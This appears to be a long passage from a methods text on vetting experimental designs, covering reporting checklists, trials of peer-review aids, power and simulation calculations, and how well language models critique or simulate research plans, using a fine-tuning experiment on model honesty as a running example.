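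There is some evidence that checklists help beginners. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) trained junior researchers to use an online tool based on CONSORT, a checklist for reports of finished trials. The junior researchers detected inadequate reporting in two-group trials more accurately than the journals' usual peer review did, though their training may explain part of the difference. They were looking for missing information, and a report can contain everything CONSORT requires and still describe an unsound design.

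### What the items ask

ARRIVE is the equivalent checklist for animal experiments. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) updated it and reorganised it into 21 items. The items in SPIRIT and ARRIVE can be sorted into three groups by what a reviewer has to decide.

| What the reviewer decides | Examples from SPIRIT | Examples from ARRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Is it stated? | The main outcome and when the team will measure it; how the team determined the sample size | The exact number of animals or other units in each group; how the team decided on the sample size |
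| Is it done? | Who will be unaware of which treatment each participant gets; whether staff who enrol participants can see the random sequence | Whether the team assigned animals at random; whether it prepared a protocol before the study |
| Is it right for this question? | Why the team chose this comparison treatment; how reliable and valid its instruments are, if known | How the species and model address the scientific objectives |

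Most checklist items only require information. Some of SPIRIT's 34 items have several parts, which makes 53 entries in all. On a rough count, about 40 only require information, about ten concern a safeguard, and four come close to checking whether a choice suits the question. Another reader might classify a few entries differently, but the overall pattern would be the same.

Even the items in the last row require only an explanation from the team. A protocol that compares a new arthritis drug with a placebo "because placebo trials are cheaper" meets the requirement to explain the choice of comparison. A reviewer can object only if they know that other arthritis drugs already work. ARRIVE's item on whether the species suits the objectives is not in the "Essential 10", the minimum that Percie du Sert and colleagues want journals to enforce first.

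A team can also satisfy many items about safeguards by reporting that it used none. ARRIVE calls for a description of how researchers minimised potential confounders, such as the order of treatments or the position of cages, and adds: "If confounders were not controlled, state this explicitly." The grower who put treated and untreated plants in different soils could meet this requirement by reporting that soil was not controlled. Chan and colleagues warn against using SPIRIT to judge the quality of a design, because the protocol of a poorly designed trial can address every item by fully describing the trial's faults.

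Complete information still matters because nobody can judge a sample size or a method of assignment that the plan leaves out. A checklist may also improve the design if researchers see it early enough. A researcher who has to write "we did not assign the animals at random" may decide to randomise them. Chan and colleagues make this argument for SPIRIT, but the studies they cite show only that protocols became more complete after the first version of SPIRIT appeared in 2013.

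The UK's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research (NC3Rs), which developed ARRIVE, now offers a form for experiments that have not started. NC3Rs' *Introducing the ARRIVE study plan* describes the form's questions, which help researchers minimise bias and choose a sample size and analysis. Animal care staff and ethics committees can use the completed form to assess how rigorous the study is likely to be.

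Several checklist items fit the honesty fine-tuning plan, although nobody wrote these lists for machine learning. A reviewer using ARRIVE would notice that the team neither justifies using 20 prompts nor explains how it will divide them between the models. The plan would probably satisfy the item on outcome measures, because it names its measure clearly. SPIRIT's item on instruments should at least make the reviewer ask whether the classifier is valid. If the team truthfully replied that the classifier agrees with human labels on 95% of ordinary dialogues, the reviewer would still have to realise that it may do much worse on a model trained on dialogues that the same classifier picked.

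### Giving reviewers a checklist or a statistician

Journals have mostly tested checklists on finished papers. They have usually measured whether the published text became more complete rather than whether anyone found a confound.

The simplest method is to remind reviewers what to check. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials, one with reports of finished trials at seven journals and one with trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. Reviewers of half the manuscripts received an extra email listing the ten most important and poorly reported items from CONSORT or SPIRIT, with a short explanation of each and a request to check for these items and ask for any that were missing.

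| Type of article | Articles analysed | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Items adequately reported, without reminder | Difference in percentage points (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Even at the favourable end of these margins, the reminder would have added less than one item in ten. The protocols had plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the small effect. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task, and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. The reviewers may also have asked for the missing items, and the authors may not have supplied them.

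*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier trial that directly compared a checklist with statistical expertise. The researchers randomised 129 papers at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, and analysed 115. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. There were four groups: one also went to a statistical reviewer, one had clinical reviewers who received a suggested checklist, one had both additions, and one had neither. Two assessors who did not know which group each paper was in scored the manuscripts before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

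Papers with only the checklist gained 4.5 points, and papers with neither the checklist nor a statistician gained 4.7. Papers with only a statistician gained 9.1, and papers with both gained 11.3. Overall, the statistician added 5.5 points (margin of error 4.3 to 6.7) and the checklist added 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1). The statistician's effect was clear but modest, equivalent to raising five or six of the scale's 36 items by one grade out of five.

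The comparison slightly favors the statistician over the checklist. Papers assigned to a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, and any extra reviewer might have helped. The journal enclosed the checklist with its letter but never asked whether the reviewers had used it. The checklist also seemed to help by about 2 points when there was a statistician on the panel, and hardly at all otherwise. This difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if spotting a gap is more useful to a reviewer who knows how to fill it.

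The same journal later combined the two by having a senior statistician apply the checklists. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in which 92 papers were assigned to ordinary review, with or without this additional one. The statistician spent an average of 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 minutes writing the review, which contained between 13 and 14 suggestions. Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of the others. But the trial's main measure, the average gain on a five-point scale, was only 0.25 higher with the extra review, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.54, and the researchers did not consider the benefit definitely shown.

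This helps explain why Bruce and colleagues found no clear benefit from checklists in their synthesis of peer-review trials. Their estimate pools two trials from *Medicina Clínica*, and the manuscript count matches these two, so it seems to average the effect of a checklist posted to clinicians with the effect of one that a statistician worked through line by line. Speich and colleagues interpret the evidence more favourably than the 2011 trial's researchers did, and recommend that journals hire experts to check papers persistently against the guidelines.

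The statistician's influence was also limited because he saw the work only after the studies were finished. He commented on sample size in 92% of the papers, for instance by asking authors why they had chosen a particular number. An author who had no reason could only admit that or invent one. This may be part of why authors followed his suggestions less closely than those from ordinary reviewers. The researchers concluded that authors should know about the guidelines from the start of a study. If they are right, trials with finished papers may underestimate how much an expert with a checklist could improve a plan.

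### Making authors fill it in

Journals can also give the checklist to the authors, who know their experiment best. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,689 animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE*. Authors in one group had to complete the original ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which they had addressed each item. If authors did not send the checklist, the journal asked again, but it never compared their answers with the manuscript. Trained assessors then examined the 672 accepted papers.

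No paper in either group complied fully. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant requirements with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Of the 38 requirements, only the description of husbandry conditions, such as food, temperature and hours of light, improved by more than chance could easily explain, from 52.1% to 74.1%. Authors can add these details while filling in a form, but by then they can no longer randomise the animals or hide the treatment from the person who measures the results. Reporting of blinded measurement was 19% in both groups.

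Reporting may have improved in other ways. The share of papers that reported whether the researchers had randomised rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, and the share with a sample-size calculation rose from 3.5% to 7.6%. Hair and colleagues treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them formally. However, the typical paper spent nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

Authors don't always fill in these checklists accurately. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018 and found only three with a completed checklist. The checklist answers did not always match the papers, and some authors marked the animals' health as "not relevant". A team that knows the items can also write a sentence to satisfy each one without changing its experiment. This becomes a bigger problem when developers use rubrics as rewards to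 train models.

Shorter checklists and active editors may work better. Percie du Sert and colleagues cite studies in which journals used a brief checklist focused on experimental design, followed up with authors, and published much more informative papers. This was one reason they singled out ten essential items.

The *PLOS ONE* trial also showed that it can be hard to judge even whether a paper states something. Pairs of assessors, who had all passed a test on sample papers, judged each manuscript independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.90 on whether the title named the species and −0.03 on whether the manuscript specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. The unit of analysis is what the statistics count as one observation, such as a mouse or a whole litter, and a reader who doesn't know what would count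 as specifying it can't reliably tell whether a paper does.

### Language models as checkers

Paying an expert to spend more than an hour on each paper is expensive, and a language model could go through the same list in minutes. But different models may give very different answers. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same 20 published trials and the same instructions. Each model scored every trial on 37 CONSORT items, with half marks for partial compliance.

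| Model | Average compliance score | Trials scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

A journal that required a score of 90% would have passed a quarter of these papers if it had used one of the models to score them, and none if it had used either of the others. Agreement between pairs of models on individual points ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, on the same kind of scale as for the *PLOS ONE* assessors. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most about whether it explained why the trial had ended, how similar the treatments looked to people who were not supposed to know which was which, and what happened to participants who dropped out.

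Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring rules. Tsybulnik and colleagues told the models to give no marks for points that did not apply to a trial. If a trial ran to its planned end, one model might treat the question of why it stopped as answered and another as inapplicable, and their scores would differ by a full mark. Clearer instructions could reduce these differences. Averaging the three models' scores also gave a more reliable result than using any one model's score.

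The study cannot show which model was right, because no human experts scored the 20 trials. Human experts would not have agreed perfectly either. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers agreed completely on whether trial reports stated who could take part, but their agreement was only 0.53 on how well the trials had concealed the assignment of treatments. Models and people both seem to find items harder when they have to decide how much detail is enough.

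### Checking a diagram against rules

Some of these disagreements arise because a checker has to interpret prose. The Experimental Design Assistant, a free online tool that NC3Rs launched in 2015, avoids this by having researchers draw their experiment as a diagram that a computer can read. Percie du Sert, Bamsey and colleagues (2017) explain how it works in *The Experimental Design Assistant*. The researcher adds a box for each group, treatment, measurement and variable, connects the boxes and fills in the details. The program then compares the diagram with a set of rules (about 140 in 2017) and attaches an error, warning or piece of advice to the relevant box. The researcher can revise the diagram and run the check again.

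Some rules check for missing information, as a checklist does. The program flags a design if the researcher has not specified how animals will be assigned to groups or has made no provision for blinding. Other rules compare parts of the design with each other and can detect when two variables may be confounded. If the tomato grower drew soil as a variable and put all the treated plants in one kind of soil, such a rule could flag the problem without any information about tomatoes.

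The program also carries out some of the safeguards it recommends. It can calculate a sample size, generate a random sequence and send that sequence directly to a third person, so that the experimenter doesn't know which animal gets which treatment. When the design is finished, the program produces a report that the researcher can attach to a grant application. The report includes any feedback the researcher has not addressed, so reviewers can start with those points.

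Percie du Sert and colleagues developed the rules partly in workshops where they examined diagrams of flawed experiments and noted what a statistician would ask. They offer anecdotal evidence that the diagrams help teams discuss their plans, but do not report how many flaws the rules catch or miss.

The program's main weakness is that it can compare only the variables someone has put in the diagram. It reduces this problem for animal research by suggesting a list of common nuisance variables, including time of day, litter and cage position. The list would not help the honesty team, because it doesn't include extra training or a classifier's bias toward certain phrases. The developers do not intend the program to replace a statistician, even for animal experiments. They compare drawing the diagram to the fact-finding conversation a researcher would have at a first meeting with a statistician.

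## Calculating and simulating a design before running it

Researchers can calculate some properties of a design instead of estimating them by eye. Sample size is the most familiar example. A reviewer who suspects that 20 prompts are too few for the honesty experiment can work out how many the team needs, given a plausible effect size.

### Sample size and power

Suppose the original model deceives the user on 30% of prompts, and the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 15%. The number of prompts that each model has to answer is about

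*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two deception rates, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risks the team will accept. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, which makes *z*₁ 1.96, and want 80% power, which makes *z*₂ 0.84. The team therefore needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15² ≈ 118

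prompts per model, about six times as many as it planned.

The same arithmetic gives the power of the original plan. With 20 prompts per model, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one) is about 13 percentage points. A difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or roughly 25 points here. If the true fall is 15 points, the experiment will measure a fall of at least 25 points only about 21% of the time.

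The formula assumes that each prompt provides separate information, so 118 rewordings of the same few prompts would not be enough.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

If the team runs the experiment with 20 prompts and gets a significant result anyway, the fall it reports will be too large. With a true fall of 15 points, the result is significant only when chance makes the measured fall considerably bigger. On average, the significant results would show a fall of about 33 points, more than twice the real one.

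In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this average overestimate the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, a significant result also has a considerable risk of pointing in the wrong direction.

One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points. Barack Obama's support had varied by only 7 points in polls during the whole 2012 campaign, so they considered even a 2-point difference near the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. A significant result would exaggerate the difference almost tenfold on average, and would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

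An exaggerated result can also make the next weak study look adequate. In the honesty experiment, a typical significant result would be a fall from 40% to 7%. A second team that believed those figures would calculate that it needed 22 prompts per model, and might conclude that the first team's 20 was nearly enough.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admits that he would not typically use these calculations because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), who notes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that the original article had recommended them quite forcefully. They disagree about how useful the calculations are in practice. A reader who sees a significant result from a small study still has good reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the estimate.

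### Choosing the effect size

The figure of 118 prompts depends on the assumed fall from 30% to 15%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| True deception rate after training (30% before) | Power with 20 prompts per model | Average exaggeration if significant | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.3 times | 33 |
| 15% | 21% | 2.2 times | 118 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.3 times | 291 |
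| 25% | 6% | 6.7 times | 1,248 |

A team that can run only 33 prompts can make that number look sufficient by predicting a fall to 5%. Gelman and Carlin note that researchers have a strong motive to do this when a funder requires a power calculation. They borrow the term "sample size samba" for adjusting the expected effect to defend a sample size.

They also criticise the two usual ways of choosing an effect honestly. Estimates from earlier studies tend to be too high, for the reason just described, and the smallest effect that would be important may be larger than any the treatment is likely to have. The second objection is less serious when the result will guide a specific decision. If the honesty team would use the training only for a reduction in deception of at least 15 points, failing to detect a 5-point reduction would matter little to the team.

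Some researchers acknowledge that the choice of effect size can be arbitrary. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a language model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The researchers wanted 90% power to detect a 25% reduction in persuasion, which they regarded as a reasonable smallest effect of interest, but wrote, "We have no scientific justification for this number." A reviewer can check their calculation that detecting such an effect requires 500 people in each group, but would need to know about persuasion to judge whether a 25% reduction is realistic.

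### Simulating the whole experiment

The formula covers a simple comparison of two rates. For a more complicated design, researchers can simulate the experiment thousands of times on a computer. In *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs*, Blair, Cooper and colleagues (2019) propose first describing the design in four parts, precisely enough to write it as computer code.

| Part | What it contains | In the honesty plan |
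|---|---|---|
| Model | The assumed world: the variables, how they affect each other and how they vary | How often each model deceives, and why |
| Inquiry | The question, which has a definite answer in the assumed world | How far does the honest content of the dialogues reduce deception? |
| Data strategy | How the researchers choose units, assign treatments and measure outcomes | One fine-tuned model and the original, with 20 prompts each |
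| Answer strategy | How the researchers turn the data into an answer | The difference between the two deception rates, with a significance test |

The simulation then has five steps:

1. Work out the correct answer to the inquiry in the assumed world.
2. Generate a set of fake data by following the data strategy.
3. Apply the planned analysis, and record the estimate, its margin of error and whether it is significant.
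4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Summarise the results. Bias is the average difference between the estimates and the correct answer. Power is the share of runs with a significant result. Coverage is the share of runs in which the margin of error includes the correct answer, which should be 95% for a 95% margin.

In a simulation, researchers choose the correct answer themselves, so they can measure bias by checking every estimate against it. They can't do this in a real experiment because the correct answer is unknown.

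Simulation can show how a design's power varies with the feature tested and the size of the effect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested whether the layout of a configuration file affects how well a coding agent follows the instructions in it, with 50 runs per condition. In simulations based on the main set of runs, the design had at least 98% power to detect a 15-point change in compliance for every feature of the file. For a 10-point change, power was 99% for the position of an instruction but only 70% for the size of the file.

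Ordinary power calculators can't fully evaluate many designs. Blair and colleagues tried the available tools on an experiment in which the chance of receiving the treatment differed between groups of participants. None could take full account of this, and none calculated bias or coverage. The team's simulations also showed why power alone can mislead. One method of analysis had the most power partly because it underestimated the uncertainty in its estimates, so its margins of error missed the correct answer too often.

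Simulation can also help a team choose between designs. Suppose the honesty team wants to test both the training and a written instruction to be honest. It could compare three groups (neither treatment, training only and instruction only) or add a fourth group that gets both. Blair and colleagues simulated a similar choice. The four-group design has more power when neither treatment changes the other's effect, because it estimates each effect by comparing one half of the sample with the other half, instead of one third with another third. But if the treatments do change each other's effects and the analysis ignores this, the estimate of each treatment's effect on its own is biased.

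### Adding a confound to the simulated world

In its first simulation, the honesty team would probably assume that honest content causes the whole drop from 30% to 15%. With 118 prompts per model, the simulation would show no bias, 95% coverage and 80% power, so the design would look good.

A reviewer who knows that fine-tuning on ordinary text can also make models more truthful would change one line of the model. In the reviewer's world, any extra training lowers deception by 10 points, and honest content lowers it by another 5. The fine-tuned model still deceives on 15% of prompts, so the data look exactly as they did before. But the correct answer to the inquiry is now 5 points, and the planned comparison still gives 15. Thousands of runs in this world would give approximately these results:

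| Prompts per model | Average estimate | Bias | Power | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 points | 10 points | 21% | 88% |
| 118 | 15 points | 10 points | 80% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 15 points | 10 points | Over 99% | 0% |

Using more prompts narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. Coverage is highest with 20 prompts only because the margin of error is wide enough that it usually includes the correct answer too.

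If the team replaces the original model with one trained on neutral dialogues, the bias disappears, but the power with 118 prompts drops from 80% to 17%. This is because the 80% was for detecting the combined effect of honest content and extra training. To detect the 5-point effect of honest content with 80% power, the team needs about 903 prompts per model. A reviewer who asked only for a neutral model would have fixed the bias, but the experiment would have been very likely to miss the effect.

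Blair and colleagues give a more general example. Let *X* be a supposed cause, *Y* an outcome and *Z* a confound that affects both:

*X* = *Z* + noise
*Y* = *bX* + *Z* + noise

The researcher wants to know *b*. If *Z* and both noise terms are independent and have equal variance, a simple regression of *Y* on *X* gives *b* + 0.5 on average, however large the sample. The researcher can remove the bias by assigning *X* at random, or by measuring *Z* and adjusting for it, and can simulate both methods before choosing one.

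The team could also simulate variation between training runs, which the sample-size formula ignores. Suppose honest content has no effect, both kinds of fine-tuned model deceive on 20% of prompts on average, and chance in training typically moves each model's rate by about 3 points. With one training run of each kind and 2,000 prompts per model, the planned analysis would find a significant difference about 58% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The team can fix this by training several models of each kind.

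### Worlds that nobody thought of

The confound appeared in the simulation because a reviewer already knew about it. If nobody on the team knows that ordinary training affects honesty, nobody will include that effect in the model, and the design will look unbiased even after thousands of runs. As Blair, Coppock and Humphreys write in *Research Design in the Social Sciences* (2023), a design encodes the researcher's beliefs about the world. Similarly, a programmer can easily simulate a measure mismatch, such as a classifier that mistakes an honest style for honesty, but only after someone suspects it.

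Blair and colleagues acknowledge that asking researchers to declare a model may seem to require them to assume what they want to find out. They reply that anyone who calculates power already has to assume an effect size, and that researchers can test how much the results change under other models. Testing other models helps when researchers are unsure how strong a known influence is, but it doesn't tell them which influences to include.

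A simulation can still make a disagreement between a team and its reviewer more productive, because they can vary the assumed effect of extra training instead of arguing about whether it is a serious objection. If extra training lowers deception by only 1 point and honest content lowers it by 14, the bias is too small to affect most decisions. The reviewer needs expertise to raise the objection, but the simulation shows how large the confound must be to matter.

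### Language models as simulated participants

In experiments with people, participants may also understand a question in a way its author never considered, which is hard to write into a model. Researchers usually look for such misunderstandings with a small pilot study. In 2026, several groups tried using language models as simulated participants before recruiting anyone.

*UnexpectedParrots* describes one of these tools. A language model answers each question as each of 50 invented people from the intended population, whose biographies were written without reference to the survey. A second model reads the reasoning behind the answers and looks for questions that people interpreted differently. One survey asked how often participants had encountered online content made with AI. One simulated participant chose "Often" because someone so familiar with AI would notice it, and another chose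 "Not sure" because they would not know how to recognise it. The question partly measured people's ability to detect AI content, so the tool suggested asking how often they had seen content that they *believed* was made with AI.

The researchers tested the tool on this 112-question survey, which one of them had designed. For comparison, they asked a language model to criticise the survey without simulating anyone. They also paid six people to take the survey and criticise its questions, but only two offered any criticism. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious). The average rating was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the model without simulation, and 1.53 for the human participants. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance, but the tool found 49 worthwhile problems that the model missed, and missed 11 that the model found.

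This comparison is also confounded, because the tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms, while the model without simulation was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the 49 additional problems may therefore have come from the better critic rather than from the simulated participants.

Twelve researchers then tried the tool on studies of their own. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about access to digital finance. The tool flagged a question that asked respondents who had no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, a kind of mistake the researcher had already found during fieldwork. Some participants doubted that the simulated people were realistic, and one complained of a "1980s archetype" of Indians, but still found the criticisms useful. This is reasonable, because a question can be ambiguous even if the simulated person who flagged it is unrealistic. The tool also made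 many minor objections, and the researchers lowered its severity ratings four times as often as they raised them. Neither test measured whether the revised surveys produced more accurate answers from people.

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts a written study into a program that shows information to participants, asks them questions and analyses the answers. Researchers can then run the study on language models and discover, for example, that an instruction is missing or that the analysis doesn't work. Twelve social scientists tried the tool on published studies they knew well, and all of them wanted to use it before collecting data from people. It flagged 98 missing, unclear or conflicting details in the twelve studies, including a rating scale that differed from the one used in the experiment. It found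 these while turning the papers into precise instructions, before any simulated participant had answered a question. Liu and colleagues judged the tool's usefulness mainly by the researchers' opinions, and they stress that claims about people still require human participants.

### Why simulated answers are not evidence about people

Using simulated answers as the study's data costs almost nothing, but a larger sample of them gives a more precise measurement of how the language model answers, which may differ from how people answer. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates that a study of a small effect with 100 people has about 52% power, and that 1,000 simulated participants would raise this to more than 99.9%. The arithmetic is correct for 1,000 people. Applying it to simulated participants is the same mistake as using 2,000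 prompts to measure the wrong effect in the honesty experiment.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that language models differ from people. In a large project that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Language models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes and give less varied answers than people do.

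Both errors make a planned study look stronger than it is. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of people's answers and the effect. If a model overstates the effect by half and understates the standard deviation by a quarter, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people the study needs.

Researchers can correct for differences between people's and models' answers by asking both the same questions, but so far the gains have been modest. In one example that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

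Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using simulated participants to find confusing tasks or choose which designs to try on people, although they warn that a model's ranking of designs may be unreliable when the real effects are small. They also suggest asking language models to generate fake datasets that contradict the researcher's expectations. These datasets could cover possibilities that nobody had thought of. For the honesty team, a model might generate a dataset in which dialogues about cooking reduce deception as much as dialogues about honesty.

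## What AI critics catch and miss

A language model can also criticise a plan without simulating anything. This takes only minutes, so a research manager could use one to check several hundred machine-written proposals. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how reliable these judgements are for machine-learning experiments. In one, models choose the sounder of two nearly identical designs, and in the other they accept or reject a single design.

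### Two designs that differ by one flaw

*Tampered ML*, which Ebadian and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 1,858 pairs of experimental designs based on 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had chosen for prominent presentation. To make each pair, a language model took notes on how one of a paper's experiments worked, marking any detail the paper left out as unspecified. It turned these notes into a proposal, typically about 1,000 words long, then planned a single flaw and wrote it into a copy. The typical edit changed 2% of the text.

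Language models also checked the pairs and rejected any in which the original misrepresented the paper, the edit made no difference to the experiment, a reader would need the paper to spot the flaw, or odd wording gave the flaw away. The researchers then dropped pairs that a panel of models had found easy, so models would probably score higher on a broader mix of flaws.

The flaws fall into eight categories, including these seven, all of which could occur in the honesty experiment:

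| Category | What goes wrong | How it could happen in the honesty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the factor under test | Only one model gets extra training |
| Blocked mechanism | The set-up removes the situation in which the method could help | The test prompts give the models no reason to deceive |
| Measurement mismatch | The measure does not match the claim | The classifier rewards an honest style |
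| Unfair comparison | One side gets an advantage | The team tunes the settings of the fine-tuned model only |
| Circular evaluation | The method and the test share a standard | The same classifier picks the dialogues and marks the answers |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A theorem or formula no longer applies | The analysis treats rewordings of one prompt as separate prompts |
| Data leakage | The method uses information it should not have | Some test prompts appear in the training dialogues |

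Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the benchmark's pairs, and data leakage only 2.8%. Low power has no category of its own, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether models can detect that a sample is too small.

Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the original design both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the design shown first would score zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if the pairs it declined to answer count as errors.

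### Order effects and the look of rigour

Some models changed their answers when the two designs were shown in the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, did so on 871 of the 1,858 pairs, almost half. Another model compared Opus 4.6's reasoning on these pairs with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of them, Opus 4.6 had identified both the flaw and why it mattered when it answered correctly, so it wasn't simply guessing. But it still chose the flawed design when it saw the same two texts in the other order. Opus 5 and Fable 5 changed their answers less often, on about one pair in six.

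The mistakes usually happened when the flawed design came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a model judges the original. In one pair, the flawed design excluded failures from a win rate. A model treated this as a warning sign in one order and as an ideal solution in the other.

Models also mistook signs of careful work for soundness. They favoured flawed designs that gave more detail, disclosed more about their methods or followed common practice. One model identified that a design leaked information to the method under test, but chose it because it disclosed the leak and the other design left the procedure unspecified. Models sometimes repeated a flawed proposal's own justification as if it were evidence. The honesty team might therefore get a better verdict by adding that it uses one classifier throughout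 "for consistency, as is standard", although this would not fix the circular measure.

Some of these errors disappeared when the researchers told models what to look for. On 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had failed, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate when told that one design in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, and more accurate still when told the category of the flaw. Part of the first gain could be luck, because the researchers chose pairs that models had already failed, and a second attempt might have gone better anyway. Luck is less likely to explain the further gain from naming the category.

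Models also did better when given separate critiques of the two designs, with the objections sorted by severity, even without being told that one design contained a planted flaw. Longer reasoning helped too, with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their highest, so choosing a better model helped more than letting a weaker one reason longer.

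### Rating one design alone

A manager usually has one plan for an experiment, not a sound version and a flawed version to compare. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models rate designs one at a time, from 0 to 100, on 1,000 of the pairs. Each model rated each design three times, and was correct on a pair if it gave the original the higher average. Opus 5 was again the best, but it was correct on only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it chose between the two designs in a single presentation of a pair, which has the same 50% chance level.

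Even 68.8% overstates how well a model would screen proposals. A model gets full credit for scoring the original 85 and the flawed copy 84, but a manager who accepted everything above 70 would run both experiments. The two tasks also seem to draw on partly different abilities, because getting a pair right in one task only weakly predicted getting it right in the other. Giving models a fixed scoring guide for each item did not close the gap.

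Seeing two designs together directs a model's attention to the choice that matters. A manager with only one plan could try to get the same effect by writing a second version, for example one with a neutral training arm, and asking the model which is sounder. But the manager would first have to suspect that the neutral arm was missing.

### Planted flaws that people disputed

A language model planned the flaws, so some may not be real flaws. To check this, Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to examine 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each person first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then read a description of the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted the flaw in 166 pairs. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, the researchers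 estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with an uncertainty range of 81% to 91%.

Most disputes were about severity rather than facts. One validator considered both versions legitimate and thought the experimenters should probably report both. Others thought the change was too small to matter, doubted that the effect was real, or needed a detail from the paper that the proposal had left out.

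The true share of valid pairs could be lower than 86%. Validators chose the flawed design 73 times, and in 46 of those cases they agreed that the flaw was real after reading the explanation. Some had presumably missed a real problem, but a confident explanation may have swayed others.

Disputed flaws could explain some of the models' errors, but probably not all. Opus 5 failed about 410 pairs. If 14% of all pairs are invalid, that is about 260 pairs. Even if Opus 5 failed all of those, it also missed a real flaw in about 150 valid pairs, so its accuracy on valid pairs would be at most about 90%.

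### How often models approve weak proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho et al., released in May 2026 and later revised) is closer to the manager's task because models have to judge whether a single proposal is sound. It has 1,099 proposals taken from conference papers, of which peer reviewers had rated 641 as sound and 458 as weak.

A language model extracted a proposal from each paper, consisting of the hypothesis and planned experiments, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Other models then split each proposal into claims and checked them against the paper. The researchers kept a proposal if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then read each proposal, wrote a justification and rated its soundness as high or low.

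With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. LLaMA 3.3, the most lenient, approved 98.0% of the weak proposals. GPT-5.4, the most critical, approved only 35.4% of them but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

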